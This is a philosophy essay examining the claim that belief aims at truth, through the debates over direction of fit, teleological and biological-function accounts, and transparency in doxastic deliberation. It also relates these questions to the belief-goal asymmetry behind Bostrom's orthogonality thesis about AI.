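# Why belief aims at truth, and whether goals have any comparable constraint

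## Beliefs, goals and the claim that belief aims at truth

Philosophers use "belief" to mean taking something to be true, such as that it is raining or that the white powder in a dish is salt. They often say that belief "aims at truth", but they disagree about what this means. The phrase has some intuitive appeal because false beliefs seem defective in a way that odd goals do not. If a man believes that snow is black, something is wrong with his belief, even if it never causes any harm. If he wants more than anything to count the grains of sand on a beach, his goal is strange, but it is hard to find a mistake in it, because there is nothing the goal was supposed to match.

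Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence draw the same contrast. They assume that as developers make a system more capable, its beliefs will become more accurate, while its goals could still be almost anything. We can call this assumption the belief-goal asymmetry. It seems to be a claim about what beliefs and goals are, so we begin with what philosophers have claimed about belief.

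### Direction of fit and acceptance

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit" with the world. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, traces the notion to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and credits John Searle with spreading it. If Ann believes the office door is shut when it is open, she should change her mind. If she instead wants the open door to be shut, nothing is wrong with her desire, and it is the door that should change. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, quotes Mark Platts as giving a standard statement of the idea. Platts called falsity "a decisive failing in a belief" but denied that a desire has failed just because it is unfulfilled.

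Platts was talking about what ought to give way. There is also a causal version, about what does give way, which Engel (2005), in *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, discusses. A belief tends to disappear when the believer perceives that things are otherwise, whereas a desire tends to persist and to move the person to act. This suits the most widely held theory of desire, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equates wanting tea with being disposed to get oneself some. (Most authors say that belief has a "mind-to-world" direction of fit and desire a "world-to-mind" one. Engel attaches the labels the other way round and means the same thing.)

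Direction of fit separates beliefs from desires, but not from assumptions or imaginings. A mathematician who wants to prove that there is no largest prime number begins by assuming that there is one. She treats the assumption as a description of how things are and draws conclusions from it, as she would with a belief. A child who imagines being an elephant also represents something as being so, without necessarily wanting to be one. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, call the common element acceptance: treating a proposition as true, whether by believing, assuming, supposing or imagining it. (Other philosophers use the word differently.) They then ask what sets belief apart from the other kinds of acceptance.

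Archer thinks the usual account of direction of fit conflates an attitude's role in inference with the conditions under which it is open to revision. If having belief's direction of fit means being open to revision when the facts are otherwise, then the mathematician's assumption lacks it, since she keeps the assumption while expecting to show that it is false. Archer would rather say that direction of fit concerns inference. "The office door is shut" can serve as a premise, as can the matching belief, assumption or fantasy, but the command "Shut the office door!" and the matching desire cannot. On this view, when an attitude is open to revision depends on its aim, not its direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* counts Platts and Lloyd Humberstone among those who instead identify belief's direction of fit with its aim at truth, and so don't treat them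 as separate features.

J. David Velleman argued in 2000 that behaviour cannot distinguish belief from other kinds of acceptance, such as imagining, because every kind disposes people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires or wishes if the accepted proposition were true. For example, a child playing elephant swings her arm as a trunk towards a chair that she imagines is a pail of water. Harvard's *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a course handout, credits Rosen with the objection that adults who imagine a bear on the table do not run away. Velleman's answer is that they also believe there is no bear, and this belief cancels the effect of the imagining. But he still has to explain why the belief overrides the imagining if the two attitudes have the same power to motivate. The dispute matters because philosophers who think belief has a distinctive role in action can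 distinguish it from imagining without giving it an aim.

Shah and Velleman look to how people acquire and drop each attitude. We adopt an assumption because it is useful in an argument and keep it for as long as it stays useful. We form and give up beliefs in response to evidence, at least to some extent, though wishful thinking gets in too. Shah and Velleman add that anyone who thinks of an attitude as a belief applies a standard to it, usually called the correctness standard:

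> A belief that *p* is correct if and only if *p* is true.

A belief is correct if and only if it is true, whether or not it is reasonable. If a dream makes a gambler certain that a horse will win, the belief is irrational, but it is correct if the horse wins. A standard of correctness does not by itself give anything an aim. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, illustrates this with lying. A false assertion is incorrect, yet liars make genuine assertions that they intend to be false. The claim that belief aims at truth therefore goes further than the claim that true beliefs are the correct ones, and it needs its own argument.

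### What Williams meant by the phrase

The phrase comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, whose essay *Deciding to believe* appeared in a collection of 1973. He set religious and moral conviction aside and wrote about plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining. He listed five features of belief, and "beliefs aim at truth" was his label for the first of them. It was a loose label, as Miriam McCormick points out in *Believing Against the Evidence*: Williams offered it as a rough summary. Under it he gathered three observations:

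1. We assess beliefs, unlike many other psychological states, as true or false.
2. To believe that *p* is to believe that *p* is true.
3. To say "I believe that *p*" is, in general, to claim that *p* is true, though in a qualified way.

Harvard's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), another handout from the same course, explains why none of these amounts to an aim. What people imagine or suppose can also be true or false, and to imagine that *p* is to imagine that *p* is true, yet nobody thinks that imagining aims at truth. The remark about saying "I believe that *p*" looks at best like a consequence of the aim. Even that is doubtful, because someone who says "She believes that *p*" does not thereby claim that *p* is true, although her belief presumably aims at truth as much as mine does.

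Later authors kept the phrase but changed its meaning, using it for a single feature that only belief has and that makes belief what it is. Engel remarks that beliefs contain no little archers shooting at the truth, so the phrase needs interpreting. Some philosophers take the aim to be a purpose of the believer or a function of the believer's cognitive system, some take it to be a norm, and some think there is little more to it than the platitudes Williams listed.

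Most people who take the aim seriously call it "constitutive", meaning that a state must have it to be a belief. Concealing has a constitutive aim too. If I put a letter in a drawer to keep it flat, I have not concealed it. To conceal it, I must put it there with the goal that somebody should not find it. I may not achieve that goal, since the person may open the drawer. In the same way, false beliefs would aim at truth as much as true ones do.

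One argument that every belief aims at truth starts from the problem of distinguishing beliefs from other attitudes, such as assumptions. If the aim at truth is the only thing that distinguishes them, then a state without that aim cannot be a belief. The inference is valid, but philosophers who distinguish beliefs by their role in action deny that the aim at truth is the only difference.

"Constitutive" can also apply to either the concept of belief or its nature. Anyone who understands the word "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried, which is a fact about the concept. People understood the word "water" for centuries without knowing that water is H2O, which is a fact about its nature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman in 2000 and Ralph Wedgwood made the aim part of the nature of belief, while Nishi Shah and Paul Boghossian made it part of the concept. Many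 in the debate hold that neither claim entails the other. The difference matters because a claim about the nature of belief covers every believer, including a dog that has never thought about beliefs, while a claim about the concept applies primarily to those who have and use the concept.

### What the aim would explain

Few people notice themselves aiming at truth whenever they form a belief. Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, suggests that the idea that belief aims at truth is attractive instead for what it might explain.

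The claim that belief aims at truth might explain why we cannot believe at will. I cannot just decide to believe that I am in Paris. Williams thought that this inability follows from the nature of belief, unlike our inability to blush on command. He argued that if I could acquire a belief at will, I could acquire it whether or not it was true, and I would know that I could. I could then hardly regard it as representing reality, which is what a belief purports to do. We can still acquire beliefs indirectly, such as through hypnosis or by following Pascal's advice to go to mass and keep company with believers. The argument is weaker against someone who claims only that we can choose what to believe when the evidence leaves a question open, because that person does not claim that we can believe without regard to truth.

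G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "I believe it is raining, but it is not". The sentence does not contradict itself, since I may believe it is raining when it isn't, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. "I assume it is raining, but it is not" sounds fine, and "I know it is raining, but it is not" is a flat contradiction, so belief seems to fall somewhere between assuming and knowing. If believing something commits a person to its truth, the speaker of Moore's sentence makes that commitment and rejects it at the same time.

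The aim might also explain the force of evidence. Suppose somebody offers me a large prize for believing that the sun is not shining, when I can see that it is. What I see bears on what it is reasonable for me to believe, but the prize does not. On the account that Owens reconstructs (and goes on to reject), this is because to count as believing something, I must be trying to believe it only if it is true, and evidence is the means to that end.

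The case for thinking that belief aims at truth depends heavily on these explanations, so it weakens if they fail. Vermaire argues that we are not rationally aiming at truth when we draw a conclusion from things we already believe. If that is right, much of what philosophers hoped to explain by this aim will need another explanation.

### Goals and the orthogonality thesis

The following terms apply to machines as well as people. An agent's world model is the part of it that represents how things are and what its actions would lead to. A final goal is what the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. Facts often change instrumental goals, because these goals depend on beliefs about what leads to what. For example, a gardener who sets off to buy roses turns back when she hears that the shop is closed, though she still wants a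 beautiful garden. The asymmetry between beliefs and goals is therefore a claim about final goals only.

The best-known statement of the orthogonality thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent artificial mind might care only about counting the sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions at the edges. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a clever one that badly wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and does not imply that every combination is equally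 likely or easy to build.

Bostrom compares his view with that of David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that some desire is always necessary. If Hume is right, then one objection to the orthogonality thesis fails. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is good, and that these would give it certain motives. But Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also have a makeup so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

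Some philosophers argue that a final goal can be mistaken. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, though it rests on no false belief. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press' blog, presents the Kantian view that knowledge ought to change what we want and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. The claim that belief aims at truth also has a rough counterpart for action. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman describes, with some impatience, a common view that people do nothing intentionally unless they see it or its consequences as desirable. That view constrains goals very little unless there are also facts about what is desirable, since the sand-counter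 no doubt finds counting desirable.

Bostrom can leave all this open because he defines intelligence narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Parfit's man could have plenty of that. But because the definition includes skill at prediction, it more or less rules out a supremely intelligent agent with a hopeless world model, whatever belief may aim at.

Even if beliefs must aim at truth to count as beliefs, and final goals have no comparable constraint, it does not follow that greater capability will correct an agent's beliefs and leave its final goals unchanged. Owens allows that someone who believes things on hopeless evidence may still be aiming at the truth, as a very poor shot may still be aiming at the target. We therefore still need to explain why more capable agents would have more accurate beliefs. The reason may be that belief aims at truth,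 or it may only be that an accurate world model is useful to an agent whatever it wants.

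## Truth as a goal or function of belief

Defenders of the teleological account (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) think that belief is literally directed at truth. They disagree about whether this purpose belongs to the believer, who is trying to get something right, or to a part of the believer's mind that serves the purpose without anyone trying to.

Philosophers who treat truth as a goal or function of belief hope to explain why a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Bird (2019), in *The aim of belief and the aim of science*, gives the example of a darts player who aims at the triple twenty. His throw succeeds if the dart lands there and fails if it lands in the triple five. If he had been aiming at the triple five, the reverse would be true. His aim sets a standard for the throw, and his having that aim is an ordinary psychological fact. If every believer aimed at truth,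 false beliefs would be failures in the same sense. This attracts naturalists, who want to explain everything, including standards of correctness, by the kinds of facts that science can describe. They would not have to add a norm of truth to those facts.

### The believer's own purpose

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argued in 2006 that to believe a proposition is to accept it with the aim of getting its truth value right. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether Tom broke a window. She aims to believe that he broke it if and only if he did, which leads her to consider evidence, such as where Tom was at the time. If she then accepts that Tom broke the window, her acceptance counts as a belief because she arrived at it with that aim. The belief succeeds if Tom did break the window.

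Owens describes the aim instead as believing something *only if* it is true. Someone who never believed anything would achieve that aim perfectly. "If and only if" avoids this problem but seems to imply that people want to believe every truth, however trivial. In *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, Steglich-Petersen (2017) replies that people have the aim only for particular propositions or classes of propositions. The teacher can want the truth about the window without wanting to know how many bricks are in the wall.

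Most beliefs do not come about in this way. When I look outside and see rain, I believe that it is raining without having tried to find anything out. Glüer and Wikforss (2013) point out in *Aiming at Truth* that small children have beliefs but arguably lack the concept of belief, and so cannot have intentions about their beliefs. Steglich-Petersen therefore allows that mechanisms below the level of intention can also realise the aim, provided they share certain features with intentional aims. He holds that all beliefs respond to truth at least weakly, whether or not anyone intended them to. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti, in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, think this claim has a problem with the beliefs about the real world that readers pick up from stories, even after a warning that the stories may contain falsehoods.

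Bird gives a different reason to doubt that the correctness standard comes from the believer's intentions. In Bird's example, Jane fears that interrogators will use a reliable lie detector on her, so she tries to acquire false beliefs about sensitive matters. If she succeeds, her beliefs are just as she intended, but they are still incorrect.

Even conscious reasoning may not fit the model. Vermaire describes asking his friend Winifred to pick up some gin for a dinner party. She thought that it was Sunday and that shops there don't sell liquor on Sundays, so she concluded that she couldn't buy gin that day. Vermaire thinks that a person rationally does one thing in order to achieve another only if she does it because she regards it as a means. A bidder who raises her hand at an auction also burns calories, but even if she wants to burn calories, that isn't her aim in raising her hand unless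 the thought of it helped move her. By this test, Winifred aimed at truth only if she drew her conclusion because she regarded believing it as a means to believing the truth. But to regard it that way, she would already have to think that she couldn't buy gin, so regarding it that way can't explain her inference.

We could suppose that Winifred had this thought in the background before she drew her conclusion. Vermaire then asks how she arrived at that thought. If she formed it in order to believe the truth, she needed another such thought before it, and so on without end. If she didn't, she took the decisive step without aiming at truth.

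Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way propose a less demanding account, on which reasoners aim at truth just by being disposed to reason in ways that are sensitive to it. Vermaire objects that being disposed toward something isn't enough to make it an aim, since he is disposed to feel drowsy when he inhales chloroform but doesn't aim to feel drowsy.

Vermaire disputes that people aim at truth when they move from evidence to conclusion. He does not deny that they pursue it when they ask questions, collect data and go over evidence. Someone who thinks the aim is the believer's own purpose could reply that Winifred adopted it when she began to wonder about the gin, and that this is enough to make the result a belief. But this would not explain why she drew that conclusion from her premises instead of a more convenient one, which the aim was supposed to explain. Vermaire's argument applies only to the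 aims of persons. He allows that natural selection may have given our judgments aims of another kind, like the gallbladder's function of helping digestion, which does not require beliefs about means and ends.

### Velleman's mixed view, and why he gave it up

In his essay of 2000, Velleman had already made room for both kinds of aim. As Harvard's handout sets it out, to believe a proposition is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true, and this aim can take either of two forms:

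- The person intends to accept the proposition only if it is true, and this intention controls whether she accepts it.
- A cognitive system in the person controls whether she accepts it, and evolution, education or both have given the system the job of ensuring that she does so only if it is true.

Whether truth is the goal of belief or its function, a belief succeeds if it is true. Velleman rejected other aims because they give the wrong standard of correctness. If belief aimed at practical success, a false but useful belief would be correct. If it aimed at knowledge, a true belief that began as a lucky guess would be incorrect.

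Velleman also used the cognitive system to explain how irrational beliefs differ from fantasies. A biased belief can be as resistant to evidence as a fantasy, but Velleman argued that something has diverted the belief from the truth, which is possible only if the system behind it tends towards truth. A fantasy has no such tendency. He did not count delusions as beliefs. According to Velleman, a man who "believes" that he is Napoleon has a fantasy in place of a belief about who he is.

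The handout credits Rosen with an objection about vision. A straight stick standing in water looks bent, even to someone who knows it is straight. Evolution gave us a visual system whose function is to show us how things are, but the stick's bent appearance is not a belief. Velleman could reply that this appearance doesn't involve accepting anything.

Velleman at first thought that the correctness standard followed from the aim, but he and Shah withdrew that claim in 2005. They still granted that it would follow if belief required an intention, since people's goals set standards for what they do in pursuit of them. But perception gives us beliefs without any intention, so the account has to cover every mechanism that tracks the truth. The derivation then needs the further premise that an attitude regulated by a truth-tracking mechanism is correct if and only if it is true. Shah had objected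 that how an attitude is regulated does not settle how it ought to turn out, and Velleman came to agree. For example, my mood may follow the weather closely, but being cheerful in the rain is not incorrect. Shah and Velleman concluded that the concept of belief must include both regulation for truth and, as a separate element, the correctness standard.

Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, thinks that another of Shah's objections, the "teleologist's dilemma" about conscious deliberation, particularly moved Velleman. Steglich-Petersen himself remains a teleologist.

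### Belief as the product of an evolved function

The example of my mood may be unfair, because my mood merely happens to follow the weather, whereas Velleman had in mind systems that exist in order to track the truth. Philosophers of biology explain this difference in terms of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the account that Ruth Millikan did much to develop, this is because there are hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood, not as a result of their noise. This history sets a standard of success and failure in the present, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, even though nobody ever intended it to pump. A thing can even fail at its function most of the time. Nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, but that is still their function.

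Some mechanisms have the function of making one thing match another. The mechanism that changes a flounder's colouring has the function of making the fish look like whatever it is lying on, so the right colour depends on the seabed. Sullivan-Bissett (2014), in *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function*, similarly argues, using Millikan's terms, that natural selection favoured our belief-producing mechanisms because they produced true beliefs, so they fail to perform their function when they produce a false one. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Biological function and epistemic normativity*, reduces the norms of good reasoning to strategies for forming true beliefs.

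Bird explains why evolution would have produced beliefs at all. A plant's roots grow towards minerals in the soil, but the plant can't use the information about where the minerals are for anything else. Complex animals decide what to do by combining information from several senses and from memory with their desires. They can only do this if the information is in a common form, and Bird takes the function of cognitive systems to be to supply such information. Because true information helps animals survive and reproduce, that function is to produce true beliefs.

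Bird does not conclude that every true belief is correct. Suppose an electrician's heart stops, she falls onto live cables, and the shocks make her heart pump. Her heart is doing what hearts are for, but it isn't working properly. Similarly, a true belief reached by a fluke does not come from a cognitive system that is working properly. Bird thinks that a correct belief must come about in the proper way, and that a true belief which does so is knowledge. His derivation therefore gives a stricter standard than the one it was meant to explain, and stricter than Velleman wanted. We can't decide which of them is right from function alone, because we still have to decide whether "correct" refers only to what the system produces or also to how it produces it.

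Bird says that his account does not imply, at least directly, anything about what anyone ought to believe. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that belief has any special norms, and traces valid prescriptions about what to believe to more general values, such as moral and personal ones. According to Bird, Papineau nevertheless accepts that we can understand the aim of belief as a biological function. The functional account therefore answers Shah's objection only in part, because it explains the sense in which a false belief is a failure, like a heart that doesn't pump, but does not establish an obligation to believe what is true.

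### What if the system evolved to be useful?

Imagine a creature whose cognitive system evolved to produce useful representations, whether or not they are true. It acts on these representations much as we act on our beliefs. Does it have beliefs with a different aim, or no beliefs?

Velleman's account implies that a creature has no beliefs if it has no mechanism whose job is to track the truth. If we turned out to be such creatures, we would have no beliefs either. Velleman thought this extremely improbable because, he said, a belief is unsettled as soon as we notice that it is false. Glüer and Wikforss answer that this only shows how our beliefs behave, and that a system could behave the same way because doing so was useful.

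Sullivan-Bissett would say that the creature has beliefs. She thinks a state is a belief because of its role in guiding action, and quotes David Armstrong's remark that beliefs are "maps by which we steer". In her view, the connection with truth is contingent, and holds for some believers because of their biological history. She also thinks our own belief-producing mechanisms have a second function, to produce beliefs that help us function well, whether or not they are true. Bird thinks this function is secondary at most, just as the heart also releases a hormone that affects the kidneys without this changing what hearts are for.

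Neither definition of belief is enough to apply the belief-goal asymmetry to a particular agent, because we also need to know what shaped the agent. If Velleman was right, beliefs must aim at truth, but the agent might steer by something else, so we would have to find out whether it has beliefs at all. If Sullivan-Bissett is right, an agent that steers by its representations does have beliefs, but we would have to find out whether they aim at truth.

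Tying belief to history also has a strange result. Donald Davidson imagined lightning in a swamp producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. "Swampman" would talk and respond to evidence just as Davidson did, but nothing in him would have evolved to do anything, so on Velleman's account he would have no beliefs. Bird suggests that anyone who finds this implausible can define functions by what a system contributes to fitness now, instead of what it contributed in the past.

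Glüer and Wikforss raise the opposite case, which they call the "wild man problem". Suppose a man's cognitive mechanisms malfunction completely. His states don't respond to evidence or fit together, and his actions make no sense in light of them. His mechanisms still have the function of producing true beliefs, so his states would still seem to be beliefs, which Glüer and Wikforss find unacceptable. Velleman could insist that the mechanisms must work at least partly, as his treatment of the man who thinks he is Napoleon suggests. But Glüer and Wikforss argue that we could then distinguish beliefs from other states by how they actually behave, and the function would be redundant.

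They prefer to say that belief aims at truth because it generally responds to evidence and provides reasons for action and further beliefs. The child playing elephant does not expect to find anything wet in her imagined pail, but she would if she believed it was a pail of water. This seems a better way to tell beliefs from imaginings than looking into their history, but it does less to explain the correctness standard. If most beliefs respond to evidence, the few that do not are unusual, but that does not make them failures. A naturalist who wants to explain why false beliefs are failures therefore has a reason to keep the claim that belief has this function, even if, as Sullivan-Bissett thinks, the function is not what makes them beliefs.

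## Why only truth seems to count when we decide what to believe

Suppose someone offers you a million dollars to believe, by this evening, that Madrid is the capital of France. You might well conclude that believing this would be good for you. But you still won't believe it, because the money has no bearing on which city is the capital of France. If you had only been asked to assume or imagine it, you could have earned the money at once.

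In doxastic deliberation, which is conscious reasoning about whether to believe something, the question whether to believe that *p* gives way to the question whether *p* is true, and we have no other way of answering it. Shah and Velleman call this transparency. They deny that Pascal's wager is a counterexample. Someone who works through the wager may decide that believing in God is in his interest, but he must still do something further, such as going to mass, before he believes.

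Steglich-Petersen points out that the first question doesn't always give way to the second. A man who dreads death can ask himself whether he would be happier if he believed in an afterlife, and decide that he would, but he can't come to believe in one directly as a result. He can also be wrong about what bears on the truth. If he takes a crucifix-shaped pattern on his toast as evidence that God exists, he may well come to believe it. Transparency therefore limits us to considerations that we *take* to bear on the truth, whether or not they do.

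Richard Moran uses the same word differently, for how we answer the question whether we *do* believe something. If a friend asks me whether I believe it will snow tomorrow, I normally think about the weather, not my own mind. Shah and Velleman note that this method can fail. A nervous passenger may reason that the plane won't crash and find that she still believes it will. The dispute about the aim of belief concerns whether *to* believe something, which is the question Nishi Shah had in mind when he introduced his sense of the term in 2003.

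Wishes can still influence beliefs. Wald (2015), in *Transparency and Reasons for Belief*, describes a husband who so longs for his wife to be faithful that he discounts good evidence that she isn't. Wald also cites research on motivated reasoning, in which people with an incentive to reach a conclusion spent longer looking at evidence for it and searching their memories for examples, presumably without realizing it. But the husband can't consciously decide that his wife is faithful on the grounds that he would be miserable otherwise.

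### Guessing and believing

Owens thinks transparency is closer to evidence against the claim that belief aims at truth, though it looks at first like good evidence for it. When we pursue an aim, we weigh it against our other aims, but when we deliberate about what to believe, only truth seems to count. Owens makes this argument, called the exclusivity objection, by comparing believing with guessing.

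Owens thinks guessing does aim at truth. Suppose somebody offers me a million dollars to guess that I am exactly seven feet tall. I don't know my exact height, but I know it is nowhere near that. I can say "I guess I'm seven feet tall", but I won't be guessing, just as I won't be shooting at a goal if I deliberately send the ball into the stands.

Suppose a quiz master asks me whether the earth has more than seven billion people, again with a million dollars at stake. If I have no idea, I should guess, because I win nothing by keeping quiet. I should guess even if I have to get the population right to within ten million. If I have to answer several questions in a short time and the quiz master is giving me clues, I may wait for a few more clues before I guess and move on. How much evidence I need before guessing depends on the prize and the time limit, and I can take both into account. But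 it would be unreasonable for me to *believe* that the earth has more than seven billion people when I have no evidence, and thinking about the prize doesn't make me believe it.

Owens argues against two ways of explaining the difference between believing and guessing while keeping the idea that belief aims at truth. The first is that believers care more than guessers about avoiding error. But no sane person cares more about avoiding a false belief about the world's population than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million dollars. The second is that believers weigh the risk of error only against other intellectual goals, such as having a comprehensive picture of the world. Owens replies that how much we want to know about a subject depends on our practical concerns, so we can't isolate a purely intellectual set of goals. And if the norms of belief did ignore most of what we care about,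 it would be even harder to see why we should obey them.

Owens also thinks that believers lack the guesser's control over when to stop. A collector of Penny Blacks (the first postage stamps) can tell herself that she has examined a stamp for long enough and must now decide whether to buy it. Nobody can make himself believe something this way. Owens grants that the importance of a question affects how much evidence a reasonable person needs, but he thinks we can't bring ourselves to believe by reflecting on this, the way we can bring ourselves to guess. He concludes that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, but not a goal that believers pursue.

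He may underestimate how much control we have over when to stop. Shah and Velleman describe someone who adds up a long column of numbers, gets 1,234, and says she won't believe it until she has checked. They think she can choose whether to treat the total as a belief or as a hypothesis she is still testing, and that practical considerations bear on this choice. If you think you see a predator in the shadows, for example, further testing could be dangerous. The choice is quite like the collector's. But while practical considerations can end the checking, they don't determine the answer. The woman already accepts the total she got, and she can't decide to believe that it is 3 because she likes the number 3.

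### Can believers weigh the aim at all?

Steglich-Petersen replied to Owens in 2009, and restates the reply in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*. He thinks people do weigh the aim of truth against other aims, but usually before they form a belief. The teacher with the broken window may decide not to find out who did it, or abandon the inquiry halfway through, because she would have to scold the culprit. But wanting to avoid scolding someone can't be her reason for forming a belief about who did it. Steglich-Petersen compares her with someone who has resolved to go to a restaurant if and only if it has good reviews. He could have weighed this aim against others before he adopted it, but while he is carrying it out only the reviews matter.

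Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2017), in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims*, object that the teacher isn't yet pursuing the aim when she asks herself whether to adopt it. We may choose the rules of a game because they make it fun, but we don't weigh fun against the rules while playing, and belief might likewise follow rules without pursuing an aim. They also distinguish belief from ordinary conditional aims. If I aim to run only when it is sunny, I can still run in the rain because I have a marathon coming up, but I can't believe something that I have failed to find true.

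Steglich-Petersen answers this last point by comparing believing to concealing, a comparison the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to him. I can run whatever I'm trying to achieve, but I can't conceal a letter if I no longer mind whether anybody finds it. Likewise, if aiming at truth is what makes a state a belief, we should expect that nobody can abandon that aim and still believe. This doesn't deal with the quiz, though. On Owens's account, a guess must also aim at truth to be a guess, yet the contestant lets the prize affect how much evidence he asks for. Steglich-Petersen still has to explain why believers can't do that.

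Conor McHugh instead denies what all these authors accept, that truth excludes other considerations when we deliberate about what to believe. He uses the term "strong exclusivity" for the claim that practical considerations can't move a deliberator either to believe something or to withhold belief. The part about withholding looks doubtful. Jane Friedman gives the example of someone who withholds belief about Middle East politics because she thinks it morally corrupt to have any beliefs on the subject, a reason that has nothing to do with what is true.

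If such cases are genuine, belief is less insulated from other concerns than Owens supposed, and in that respect it is more like an ordinary aim. But they show only that practical considerations can keep us from believing. McHugh's opponents can still ask for a case in which a reward directly leads someone to believe, and the eccentric's million dollars isn't one. (Sullivan-Bissett, in *Aims and Exclusivity*, is among those who have defended exclusivity against him.)

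### The teleologist's dilemma

Owens was criticising the idea that truth is the believer's own purpose. Shah's dilemma also threatens accounts on which truth is the function of some mechanism in the believer. Suppose a mother believes that her son is innocent, largely because she can't bear the alternative. The dilemma then goes as follows:

1. When we deliberate about whether to believe something, we treat only what we take to bear on its truth as relevant.
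2. On the teleological account, a state is a belief because an intention or a mechanism regulates it for truth. The regulation may be weak, which leaves room for other influences, or strong, which excludes them.
3. If weak regulation is enough, the mother's conviction can be a belief. But then someone deliberating about what to believe could give some weight to the benefits of a belief, as long as she also gave some weight to its truth. The account doesn't explain transparency.
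4. If belief requires strong regulation, a deliberator has to ignore everything except truth, because otherwise the result won't be a belief. But then the mother's conviction isn't a belief either, and it surely is.
5. The teleologist therefore can't explain transparency and allow for wishful thinking at the same time.

Shah doubts that even strong regulation would explain transparency. On that explanation, the deliberator would have to infer that she should attend to the truth, because she wants to form a belief and only attending to the truth will produce one. In ordinary cases, we move straight from asking whether to believe something to asking whether it is true, without making that inference.

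Shah and Velleman require only weak regulation for truth and use the concept of belief to explain transparency. They say that deliberating about whether to do something means reasoning towards a result that meets the norms for results of that kind. If I ask whether to *believe* that *p*, I am already thinking of the possible result as a belief, and so as correct if and only if *p* is true. Only the truth of *p* is then relevant. If I ask whether to assume or imagine that *p*, I haven't yet applied any particular standard.

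The mother's case is consistent with this. If she never asks whether to believe that her son is innocent, she needn't apply the standard. Even if she does ask, her fear can influence her answer, as long as she doesn't acknowledge it as a reason.

### Norms that people can break

*Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), another of the Harvard handouts, raises a difficulty with an example from chess. Finding that a bishop move would be correct doesn't settle whether to make it, because I may have a good reason to break the rules this once, or there may be several correct moves. Critics of Shah and Velleman have developed both points.

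People often break norms they accept. Wald imagines a friend asking what he thinks of her terrible haircut. He accepts a norm against lying, but he can also consider her feelings and may tell her that it looks nice. Even if reading Kant had convinced him that the norm against lying outweighs every other consideration, he might still lie out of weakness of will. But nobody consciously believes something for the money out of weakness of will. Steglich-Petersen similarly thinks that transparency is too invariable to be a matter of following a norm.

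Toribio (2013), in *Is There an ‘Ought’ in Belief?*, makes the point by comparing belief with assertion. Even if the concept of assertion implies that we ought to assert only what is true, liars knowingly assert falsehoods. Toribio suggests that the difference lies in rationality, because a liar may be perfectly rational, but it would be irrational to believe something while taking it to be false. But if the question is whether a belief would be *rational*, norms other than truth might also be relevant, and Shah and Velleman would need a separate argument to exclude them.

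Shah and Velleman say they need only a weak link between norms and motivation. Someone who applies a norm to an attitude needn't always be disposed to obey it, but she can't apply it while trying only to satisfy some competing norm. She can aim to reach the truth quickly or cautiously, because these aims are compatible with the norm of truth. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms to keep up standards of belief*, are fairly sympathetic to this part of the view. They say that if truth is the only norm a deliberator accepts, then only considerations about truth can move her *in* deliberation, and anything else influences her from outside deliberation, as wishful thinking does. This is plausible, but it assumes that she accepts no other norm for belief, and we wanted to know why she couldn't accept one that gave some weight to a million dollars.

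Wald thinks Shah and Velleman have the explanation backwards. They say we can't believe something for the sake of a reward because rewards are not reasons for belief. Wald thinks rewards would be good reasons for belief if we could respond to them, and that they fail to be reasons only because we can't. If he is right, a norm can't explain this inability, because the norm depends on it.

### Why permission is not enough

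Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof's own objection concerns what the norm requires. Nobody is obliged to believe the thousands of truths about how many blades of grass grow on the lawns of London, so Shah and Velleman treat correctness as a kind of permission: we may believe something if and only if it is true.

If I conclude that *p* is false, this norm forbids me to believe it, as it should. But if I conclude that *p* is true, the norm only permits me to believe it. I could still decline, without violating the norm, because the belief would be painful or disloyal to a friend. So the norm can't explain why, as Shah claims, settling that *p* is true also settles whether to believe it.

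Shah and Velleman say that a person who deliberates about whether to believe that *p* is committed to forming the belief if it would be correct. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reply to a similar suggestion, that deliberators are already seeking a belief one way or the other. They argue that if this is what closes the question of whether to believe that *p*, the norm isn't enough to explain transparency. And if we add that deliberation, by its nature, rules out beliefs only for being false, the norm is no longer needed to explain transparency.

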